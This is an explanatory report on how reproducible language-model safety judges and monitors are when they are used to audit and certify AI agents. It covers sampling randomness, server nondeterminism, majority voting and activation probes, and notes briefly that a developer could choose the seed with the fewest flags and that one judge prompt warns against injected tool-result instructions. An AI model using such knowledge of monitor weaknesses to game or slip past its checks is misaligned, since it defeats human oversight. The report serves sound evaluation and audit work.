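# Reproducibility of Language Model Monitors and What It Means for Certifying Agent Safety

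## Safety monitors, audit evidence and what "reproducible" means

A safety monitor is a language model that reads what an AI agent did and returns a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe". AI companies use monitors to check their own agents, and testers use them to grade more recorded runs than any team of people could read. Some of these grades appear in audits and certificates, where customers or regulators treat them as evidence about the agent. But a monitor can return different verdicts on the same record, because language models choose their words partly at random, servers may compute the same request slightly differently from one minute to the next, and providers replace the models behind their services. Researchers who study the reproducibility of monitors measure how often verdicts change for these reasons, and ask what a certificate can still show about an agent when they do.

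### Agents and trajectories

An AI agent acts on a task it is given, rather than just answering questions as a chatbot does. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, an account of tests that nine governments and public bodies ran together, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to reason through a problem, plan its actions, use tools and carry out the task. A tool is any program the agent can operate, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. An agent that handles refunds might read a customer's email, look up the order and then instruct the payment system to return the money.

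The full record of one such run, called a trajectory, includes the instructions, messages, tool calls and the tools' outputs. A monitor needs all of it because an agent can take harmful steps to reach a harmless outcome. For example, the refund agent may pay the right customer the right amount after opening forty other customers' files. The testers in the joint exercise concluded that the trajectory deserves as much attention as the task's outcome. They also advised capturing the agent's reasoning, which can reveal unsafe thinking in a run that did no damage.

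### How a judge is built

A judge is a monitor that scores recorded behaviour in a test or an audit. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) write a judge as a function, *v* = *J*(π, τ), that takes a written safety policy π and a trajectory τ and returns a verdict *v*, either SAFE or UNSAFE.

The model receives the policy, the trajectory and the request for a verdict as one long text, called the prompt. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) reproduces a complete one. It starts with the user's request, followed by up to 8,000 characters of the context available to the agent, with each piece labelled by source and how far to trust it, and then the whole trajectory. The judge is then told to assess separately whether the agent stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it did or enabled anything unsafe, even if the user explicitly asked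 for it. The judge must first name the strongest sign of risk and the strongest evidence against it, and must not flag safe refusals or harmless read-only operations just because harm is conceivable. The prompt ends by specifying the data fields for the answer and telling the judge to proceed.

The policy determines the right answer as well as guiding the judge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), which concerns judges of user requests rather than of trajectories, each request has a category of harm and a level of severity, and the policy determines which combinations count as unsafe. The same trajectory can therefore be unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one. ASSEBench, a public collection of agent records, includes both a strict and a lenient human label for each of 1,476 trajectories. Weng and colleagues call a trajectory ambiguous when its two labels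 differ, and report that about 10% are ambiguous.

A language model produces text, and a program has to find the verdict in it. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that assist with everyday tasks, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge reads the full log and fills in a structured form with "Safe" or "Unsafe" and its reasons. Its prompt changes with the type of attack, and one version includes a warning that any "system notification" inside a tool's results is a forgery and that an agent which obeys it has failed. Even a structured form can be unusable. Weng and colleagues gave Google's Gemini-3-Flash 300 trajectories to judge, allowed up to two retries when the program could not read the answer, and ended with only 245 usable items. Anyone who counts flagged trajectories has to decide how to treat the unusable ones.

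A judge is a model plus a policy, a prompt, a set of settings and a rule for reading the answer, so two auditors who both report that they "used GPT-4.1" may have used quite different judges.

### Scoring afterwards and watching live

A runtime monitor reads an agent's actions while the agent works, and can raise an alarm or block a step. It has less information than a judge, which reads the finished trajectory, and it must decide before the next action goes through. If it blocks a payment, the rest of the original run never happens, so nobody can check whether the agent would have gone on to do harm. A judge's verdict doesn't change the trajectory, so anyone who has the file can submit it to the judge again.

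Real systems combine features of monitors and judges. IT Brief Australia reported on a system, disclosed by OpenAI in March 2026, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their end and sent suspicious cases to people. The system read finished records, as a judge does, but its purpose was to catch incidents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitoring as of October: activation probes, which check the model's internal numbers for warning signs, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this sort of monitoring as a source of knowledge separate from fixed tests.

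Weng and colleagues call language model judges the de facto evaluator for agent safety, and note that model rankings and deployment decisions depend on their verdicts. In the assurance pilot reported in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), human review and language model judges were the two most popular ways to evaluate test results, though many participants thought the judges needed controls. Certification is starting to involve testing as well. Schellman, an audit firm, describes technical evaluation testing as one step towards a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Tests of agents produce trajectories, which a person or a model has to read.

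### What auditors mean by evidence

Financial auditors have settled rules on what may support a formal opinion. These rules do not bind anyone who certifies an AI agent, but the questions they address apply well to that work too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States, defines audit evidence in its standard *AS 1105* as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion, including information that contradicts the client's account.

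Such evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. The international standard, ISA 500, defines appropriateness the same way in the text published by New Zealand's standard-setter, XRB (2026). IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international standards, has proposed a revision that would adapt the definition of audit evidence to digital records and strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* gives December 15, 2026, as the deadline for comments, so the revision is not yet in force. The board prefers general principles to rules for particular technologies, so a special rule for language model judges is unlikely.

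Relevance depends on the claim. If a certificate covers the claim that an agent does not leak customer data, verdicts under a policy about violent content are irrelevant, however accurate they are. Reliability depends on where the evidence comes from and how the auditor obtained it. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain themselves above evidence they obtain indirectly. By that ordering, verdicts from a judge that the auditor ran on original trajectories are more reliable than a table of verdicts in the developer's slides. An auditor who takes information from the company must also test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. For an agent, testing completeness would mean checking that the developer has handed over every run, including the unfavorable ones.

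In AS 1105, the PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence." This applies directly to automated judging. Running a judge on ten times as many trajectories is easy, but it doesn't answer doubts about the judge, because a judge that misses a certain kind of data leak will go on missing it.

AS 1105 includes a procedure called reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out a procedure or control that company staff originally performed. To reperform a language model judge's work, the auditor can run the judge again on the stored trajectories and compare the counts. If two people add up the same ledger and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake, but two runs of a judge can differ even when both auditors followed the procedure exactly. The auditor must still resolve the difference, because AS 1105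 requires further procedures when evidence from one source conflicts with evidence from another or when its reliability is in doubt.

It is less clear what those procedures should be for a judge. Clegg, Hawkins and Habli (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, accept that many language tasks will never yield deterministic evaluations. They propose combining several weighted measures and sending critical judgments to a person when the evaluators agree too little. Their cases are access schedules at nuclear sites and the triage of hospital patients from referral letters, where a wrong reading can hurt someone. The proposal uses disagreement to decide where people should look, so it works only if someone measures that disagreement.

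AS 1105 also has rules for a specialist whom the company employs or engages, and these may be the rules that best fit a judge set up by the developer. The auditor has to examine the specialist's data, assumptions and methods, and needs more persuasive evidence the more the company can influence the specialist's findings. A developer who picks the judge's model and writes its policy has a great deal of influence. Outside scrutiny of this sort has begun on a small scale. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week arrangement in which staff from the AI evaluation organisation Transluce work on site and assess OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

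### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

"Reproducible" has a narrower meaning in measurement science than in ordinary speech. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the field's standard dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology. Under its *repeatability condition of measurement*, someone measures the same or similar objects again within a short time, with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. *Measurement repeatability* is the precision of a measurement under those conditions, or how closely the repeated results agree. Reproducibility is the precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems change.

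For a judge, the object being measured is the trajectory, and the procedure is the policy and the prompt. The measuring system is the model together with its serving configuration, which is the hardware, numerical precision, software and settings it runs on. A rerun repeats the same judging request with nothing deliberately changed. Repeatability is agreement between reruns under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement when conditions change, such as the month, server, judge, wording or laboratory. Weng and colleagues tested repeatability by sending each judge the identical prompt three times and checking how often its verdicts changed. They tested reproducibility by rewording the policy without altering its meaning.

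Metrologists also use a term between repeatability and reproducibility, "intermediate precision". AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* defines it as precision when the procedure and location stay fixed over a long period but the operators, calibrations or measuring systems may change. If an auditor reruns a judge after a month through the same online service, the rerun tests intermediate precision, although most people would call it a test of reproducibility. A full statement of what changed matters more than the label, and JCGM advises reporting the changed and unchanged conditions as far as practical.

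"The same conditions" are also harder to guarantee for a model on someone else's servers than for a balance on a laboratory bench. Two requests sent a second apart may reach different machines, and the sender cannot tell. The usual statistics don't transfer directly either. ISO 5725-2 (ISO, 2019), an edition since withdrawn, describes how to estimate repeatability and reproducibility from an experiment in which several laboratories apply one method, but it covers only methods that produce a single number on a continuous scale. "Safe" and "unsafe" are not values on such a scale, so studies of judges count how often verdicts agree.

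A verdict is valid if it is correct under the policy. Repeatability and reproducibility don't guarantee validity. For example, a program that printed "safe" for every trajectory would be perfectly repeatable and reproducible, but worthless. However, a judge that gives opposite verdicts on the same trajectory under the same policy must be wrong at least some of the time, because both verdicts can't be correct.

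In the joint testing exercise, human annotators in nine languages reviewed the verdicts of two judge models on agent runs that tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. One judge differed from the annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The data set was small and annotators make mistakes too, so these figures don't cleanly measure the judges' error rates. The direction of the disagreement is more informative than its size, since in most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. An auditor could rerun a lenient judge a hundred times and get the same answer each time, and would need labels from a better source to discover the problem. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Ni (2026) observes in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* that agent evaluation still ends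 with a human reading trajectories, because automatic judges come with no guarantee on how often they are wrong.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company wants a certificate for its refund agent. The certifier collects 1,000 trajectories and runs one judge once on each, under a fixed policy. The pass mark is 20, so the agent gets its certificate if the judge flags 20 or fewer trajectories as unsafe, and fails if the judge flags 21 or more.

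Suppose we knew each trajectory's verdict probability, the chance that this judge calls it unsafe on a single run. The trajectories fall into three groups.

| Group | Number of trajectories | Verdict probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged on every run | 10 | 1 |
| Close-call items | 20 | 0.5 |
| Never flagged | 970 | 0 |

A close-call item is a trajectory whose probability of being flagged is well away from both 0 and 1. Here the judge flags each of the 20 independently with probability 0.5. A real judge's probabilities would be spread out instead of taking only three values, and a real certifier would see only the verdicts from a single run. The table also doesn't show which trajectories are unsafe. The 10 that the judge always flags could be false alarms, and some of the 970 that it never flags could be leaks.

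## Why sampling makes one judge give two verdicts

In the invented example, the judge flags each of the 20 close-call trajectories with probability 0.5. This kind of randomness comes mainly from sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a program then draws one at random.

### From scores to a drawn word

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how a model produces one. The model processes all the text so far, which for a judge means the policy, the trajectory and anything the judge has already written. It then calculates a score for each token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores can be positive or negative, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

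*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the top token gets nearly all the probability, and a high temperature narrows them. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four candidate tokens, the top token has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.45 at 2.

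Suppose a judge has to answer with a single token, and SAFE scores 0.85 higher than UNSAFE. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of UNSAFE at temperature *T* is 1 / (1 + exp(0.85 / *T*)), which is 30% at a temperature of 1, 15% at 0.5 and 0.02% at 0.1.

To draw a token, the program generates a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.3 gives UNSAFE and any other number gives SAFE. Two runs on the same trajectory can therefore end in opposite verdicts even if the model calculated the same scores both times.

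### Judges that reason before they answer

The program adds each drawn token to the text, and the model then calculates new scores for the next one. An early draw can therefore affect everything that follows. Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, so an early draw in the reasoning can change the verdict.

For a judge that reasons first, the verdict probability *p* is a sum over every line of reasoning *r* that the judge might write:

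*p* = Σ*ᵣ* P(*r*) × P(unsafe | *r*)

Take the refund agent that paid the right customer but opened forty other customers' files. Suppose the judge's reasoning can start in three ways, with made-up probabilities at a temperature of 1:

| The reasoning starts with | Chance of this start | Chance of "unsafe" afterwards | Contribution to *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct payment | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
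| The forty opened files | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| The lack of permission | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |

The verdict probability is 0.56, close to a coin toss. But once the reasoning has started, one of the two verdicts has a probability of at least 0.9, so the verdict looks reliable in any one run. An auditor who checked only the probability of the final word would miss most of the randomness.

Nobody can calculate this sum for a real judge because there are too many possible texts. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The practical way to estimate *p* is to run the judge many times and count its verdicts.

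Some judges always reason before giving a verdict. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn off that model's reasoning, and responses omit the reasoning text by default. If two runs give different verdicts, an auditor who keeps the default cannot see where their reasoning diverged.

### How often two reruns disagree

If two runs are independent and each returns "unsafe" with probability *p*, the chance that the first returns "unsafe" and the second "safe" is *p*(1 − *p*). The reverse is equally likely, so the chance of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This peaks at 50% when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 18% at 0.9 and about 2% at 0.99. The formula is symmetrical, so a trajectory that the judge flags 10% of the time also gets split verdicts on 18% of pairs.

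In the invented example, two runs disagree on average on 10 of the 20 close-call trajectories and on none of the other 980. They therefore agree on 99% of all trajectories. Even so, the flagged total could in principle be anything from 10 to 30, and the pass mark is 20.

A real judge did slightly worse than this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), returning the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed the same agent episode twice. The paper treats this figure as evidence that the judge is steady. That is fair for studying why different evaluators disagree, but the figure is less reassuring for a certificate whose result depends on a few trajectories near the pass mark.

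The number of close-call items also depends on the material being judged. *The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 study of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, used Claude 3.5 Haiku as a judge at its default temperature. For some prompts, a chatbot gave five identical replies, so any difference in the labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts when the replies came from a Llama model, but for 9 of 154 when they came from Qwen 2.5. A judge's consistency on one agent's trajectories is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on another's.

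### Seeds and greedy decoding

The draws use pseudorandom numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so a rerun with that seed reproduces the text exactly if the model's probabilities also stay the same.

Fixing the seed doesn't change the verdict probability *p*. If *p* is 0.5, about half of all seeds give "unsafe" and the rest give "safe". A fixed seed makes the verdict repeatable, but the result then depends on which seed was chosen. A developer who can try several seeds could report the one with the lowest flagged count.

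Online services have never promised identical outputs for repeated requests. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) offered "(mostly) consistent outputs". Microsoft describes its own seed setting as a best effort and warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable, which is a problem for judges that write long reasoning. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated in its older interface and that the newer one doesn't have it.

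In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so there is no random draw. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero in the softmax formula, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding. The top-k setting keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, so *k* = 1 also removes the draw by leaving a single token with probability 1.

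Greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) greatly reduces variation in a judge's scores. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 responses at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's five scores was 0.07 at a temperature of 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Although sampling changed individual scores, the average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures.

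But a greedy verdict isn't necessarily the judge's most probable one. In the table of reasoning starts, greedy decoding would begin with the correct payment, because 0.40 is the largest single probability, and would probably go on to "safe", even though sampled runs would return "unsafe" 56% of the time. An auditor using greedy decoding would get the same answer each time and see no sign that sampled verdicts were closely split.

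Even at temperature 0, a judge doesn't always give the same verdict, because small differences in a server's arithmetic can change which token ranks first. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, used the reasoning model Kimi K3 at temperature 0 to judge whether replies were usable. Four passes over the same file of 100 items found 57, 46, 49 and 52 usable replies. In the last three passes alone, the verdict changed on 18 items.

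### A safety tool that left the temperature unset

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested whether a temperature of 0 makes safety grading repeatable in aisev, an AI safety evaluation tool that the Japanese AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) released as open-source software in September 2025. Tamba found that aisev called its grader, the model that returns a pass or fail, without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0.

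Items near the boundary between pass and fail changed verdict across identical runs. For some, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, which is about the highest possible with two verdicts. The grader's verdicts on those items were effectively random, but anyone who ran aisev once would have seen an ordinary pass or fail.

Tamba then tried to fix the problem by controlling the sampling. The tests used 690 calls to models from two providers, across three capability tiers and five sampling configurations. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the verdict changes but didn't eliminate them. Even with top-k set to 1, which forces greedy decoding, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items got different verdicts.

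Tamba studied only seven items, chosen because they were borderline. The result shows that forced greedy decoding can fail, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how often it would fail on 1,000 ordinary trajectories. The paper is also short and has a single author. The Kimi K3 result makes the finding more believable because its 100 items were a general test set, not a selection of hard cases.

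The missing setting in aisev is easy to correct, but a similar fault can occur in code that looks right. Agno, which makes software for building agents, found and fixed an error in its connection to Claude that treated a temperature of 0 as unset, so the default near 1.0 applied. An auditor checking the temperature should therefore look at the request that reached the provider as well as the settings file. Tamba recommends that testing tools report, alongside the scores, how much a grader's verdicts vary on the same input, which would have exposed both faults.

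### Providers are withdrawing the temperature setting

Tamba also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) confirm that these models return an error if a request changes the default temperature, top-k or top-p. (Top-p keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability.) Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, has the same restriction, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also reject these settings. The November 3 notes still mention requests that change these settings on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

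A table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on the company's forum, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when the user sets its reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI lists "none" as an option for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so auditors can't get Sol's temperature setting back by turning off its reasoning.

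This leaves some auditors to choose between a newer judge that they must sample and an older one that they can decode greedily. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading, had four OpenAI models each grade the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of 0, gave 65% of the students exactly the same score every time, compared with 13% for GPT-5, which required a temperature of 1. These models differ in much more than temperature, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

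A judge's average results can still be useful when its temperature can't be set to 0. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on agents' tool calls, could not use a temperature of 0 with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it found that average agreement moved by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Individual verdicts can change while the average stays steady, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A developer comparing two judges may need only the average, but a certifier with a pass mark of 20 has to count individual verdicts.

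### What majority voting can fix

If auditors can't remove the randomness, they can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. With five independent votes, the chance of an "unsafe" majority is the chance of at least three "unsafe" verdicts:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Chance of "unsafe" in one run | Chance of "unsafe" from five votes | Two single runs disagree | Two five-vote verdicts disagree |
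|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 42% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 42% | 27% |
| 90% | 99% | 18% | 2% |

Majority voting works well on trajectories where the judge already leans strongly one way, but it has no effect at 50% and very little close to 50%. If the judge returns "unsafe" 55% of the time, the majority of five votes will be "unsafe" only 59% of the time, and reaching 95% would take roughly 270 votes.

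Voting also reinforces a judge's errors when the judge is wrong more often than right. Suppose a judge flags an unsafe trajectory in only 30% of runs. A majority vote over five runs would flag it only 16% of the time, so the verdict becomes more repeatable but more often wrong. *CyclicJudge* (2026) suggests that such persistent errors can matter far more than sampling. On two tests that used judges to score conversations, differences between the judges' typical scores contributed about a hundred times as much variation as the remaining randomness.

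Some evidence still suggests that repeated sampling improves judgments overall. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that combining several sampled scores matched human ratings better than using one greedy score, and that averaging worked better than taking the majority. An average can reflect a split between scores of 4 and 5, which a majority vote discards. The equivalent for safety verdicts is to report that three of five runs returned "unsafe", rather than only the majority verdict.

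*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of judges that compare the safety of two answers, also recommends repeating and averaging runs for judges whose votes change. It notes that a changed vote may be harmless, since it can mean the judge rates both answers about equally safe. That is a reasonable defence of the judge, but a certifier with a fixed pass mark still has to count a borderline trajectory as either safe or unsafe.

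In the invented example, taking five votes on every trajectory would require 5,000 judging requests and still leave each of the 20 close-call items with a 50% chance of being flagged. A certifier might try to save money by rerunning only the flagged trajectories and keeping the flags that the second run confirms. This would bias the result because the second run can only remove flags. On average, 5 of the 10 close-call items flagged in the first run would lose their flags, and the expected total would fall from 20 to 15 even though the agent had not changed.

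## Why the same request can differ at temperature zero

At a temperature of 0, a judge's verdict can change between reruns only if the token scores change. The scores can change even when the model and the prompt stay the same. Computers round off as they add, so the order of addition can affect the total, and a busy server doesn't always add the same numbers in the same order.

### A sum that depends on its order

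Computers store numbers with limited precision. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 (BF16), which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, so a computer has to round anything in between to one of those two values.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043. The computer can't store values between 1 and 1.0078, so it rounds 1.0043 to 1.0078, which is slightly closer than 1. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

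FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, gives the same answer in both orders here. Extra digits make these differences smaller and rarer but don't remove them. Even in FP32, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ in the last place. A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token, many over thousands of numbers.

### How other requests change the order

A graphics processor (GPU) would be mostly idle if it handled one request at a time, so servers process many requests in a batch. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so the batch size can change from one token to the next. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, divide the work in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size.

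*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) shows how this changes a sum. Suppose each request needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the GPU has two processors. If there is only one request, the kernel gives each processor half of the sum, and the result is (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four requests, the kernel can keep both processors busy without splitting any sum, so one processor adds *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* from left to right for each request. With the values 1, 0, 0.0016 and 0.0027, and rounding to BF16 after each step, the request gets 1.0078 when it is alone and 1 when it is processed with the other three. Real kernels usually keep more digits while they add, so the differences are smaller.

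*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a row of a matrix can give different results when a GPU processes it alone and when it processes the whole matrix. When Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, he got exactly the same result each time. Many engineers used to blame parallel computing in general, because if each GPU core added its part to a running total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which core was quickest. He rejects this explanation for language models because the kernels that generate text almost never add in that way.

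The server lacks batch invariance, so a request's result can depend on which other requests are processed with it. The server would return the same outputs if it received the same requests in the same batches, but each user controls only their own requests, and the rest depend on how busy the service is. According to the post, this also happens on processors other than GPUs.

To illustrate the older explanation, the post quotes a passage that also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. Their experiments varied the batch size and the hardware, so their results fit either explanation. The difference matters to an auditor because, if core timing were the cause, a judge could give different verdicts even when it ran alone on the auditor's own machine.

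*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) provides good evidence against that. The experimenters gave models 80 tasks that involved several rounds of tool use, sending requests one at a time at temperature 0. When the server computed every prompt from scratch, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations tested.

The same experiment also found a cause unrelated to other users. Servers often use prefix caching, which stores the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. This can also change the order in which numbers are added. For Qwen2.5-7B, runs with and without reuse differed in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits.

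Each of those tasks took about ten requests, so the percentages would probably be lower for a single judging request. But judges are prone to the problem because all their prompts can start with the same policy, and a rerun repeats the whole prompt. The server may compute a trajectory from scratch the first time and find much of it in the cache the second time, so an auditor who reruns a judge within minutes may be comparing two different calculations.

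### How one token changes a verdict

Most of these differences don't change the output, because the top token usually leads by more than the rounding error. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and "have" had 43.91%. Under another configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

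To measure how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, and asked for 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8. When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

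Once two outputs for the same request differ, they rarely match again for long. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

Whether a near-tie changes a judge's verdict depends on where it falls. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true, so a judge could make a change like that and still reach the same verdict. But in the earlier made-up example of the refund agent, the judge's reasoning starts with the correct payment 40% of the time and with the forty opened files 35% of the time. A shift as large as the one between "know" and "have" would make the files the more likely start. The chance of "unsafe" afterwards would then rise from 5% to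 90%, so the greedy verdict would probably change.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two of OpenAI's smaller models at temperature zero and gave rounding and batching on the server as the likely cause.

### What precision and hardware change

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in 2025. They ran each model with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, varied most. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, had a standard deviation across the configurations of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens.

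The two models that did not reason at length varied by less than 2 percentage points on the same problems. Long reasoning creates more chances for a near-tie between the top two tokens, and the researchers found that the probabilities of these tokens were often very close in reasoning models. The same problem can affect judges that reason before they answer.

The size of the test also matters. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point in BF16. In FP32 it was still 0.12 points, so 32-bit precision did not remove every difference.

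The results show that two laboratories can run the same model with the same prompt and settings and get different outputs because they use different GPUs. Any description of a judge should therefore include the type and number of GPUs and the numerical format. The models tested are old now, though, and mathematics scores don't measure how often a safety verdict would change.

### Probes change less than the text they read

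Activation probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and don't generate text. Rounding differences can affect their output, but the divergence that follows one changed token can't, unless the text they read changes.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) separated these effects by training probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying the batch size and numerical format, and counting how many verdicts changed on the same examples.

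| What the probe read | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The end of the prompt | 0.076% |
| The 20th generated token, where the two runs' tokens matched | 0.15% |
| The 20th generated token, where the two runs' texts had diverged | 12.9% |

Khatri found that in FP32, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 evaluations and none of the generated tokens. In BF16, changing the batch size changed the first token in 2.1% of examples. By the 20th token, the two runs' tokens differed in 25% of examples.

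The probe's verdict is therefore much more stable than the model's text. In BF16, changing the batch size was about 15 times as likely to change the model's next token as the probe's verdict on the same prompt. The probe chooses between two classes that are usually far apart, while the model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, and the top two are often close.

This suggests that probes have an advantage in an audit. A stored trajectory is fixed text, so a probe can read it without generating anything, as Khatri's probes do at the end of the prompt. A language model judge has to write new text before it gives a verdict, and that text can differ between runs. The advantage is smaller for a probe that monitors an agent live, because the agent's text may depend on the server's load.

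As in the earlier tests of judges, individual verdicts changed even though the average stayed steady. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed between runs, in almost equal numbers each way, while accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points.

However, the probes classified film reviews and spam messages. Safety probes must raise very few false alarms on less clear-cut material, so Khatri expects them to be more sensitive. The batches were also small, with at most 16 requests.

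### Keeping the order of addition fixed

The simplest remedy is to send a judge one request at a time, with prefix caching turned off. This worked in every configuration that *Same Request, Different Answer* tested. It wastes most of the GPU's capacity, which a certifier with 1,000 trajectories and no deadline might accept but a company that monitors all its agents could not.

Another option is FP32, which made results far more stable in both Yuan's and Khatri's experiments. It needs twice as much memory as a 16-bit format, and Khatri had to move two of the three models to a larger GPU to use it. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory needed by storing the model's weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

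Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem more directly by using the same order of addition for every batch size. In the example with four numbers, the kernel would always calculate (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), even when it would be faster to give each processor whole requests. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

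SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, added a deterministic mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (September 2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with the mode's two faster options for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

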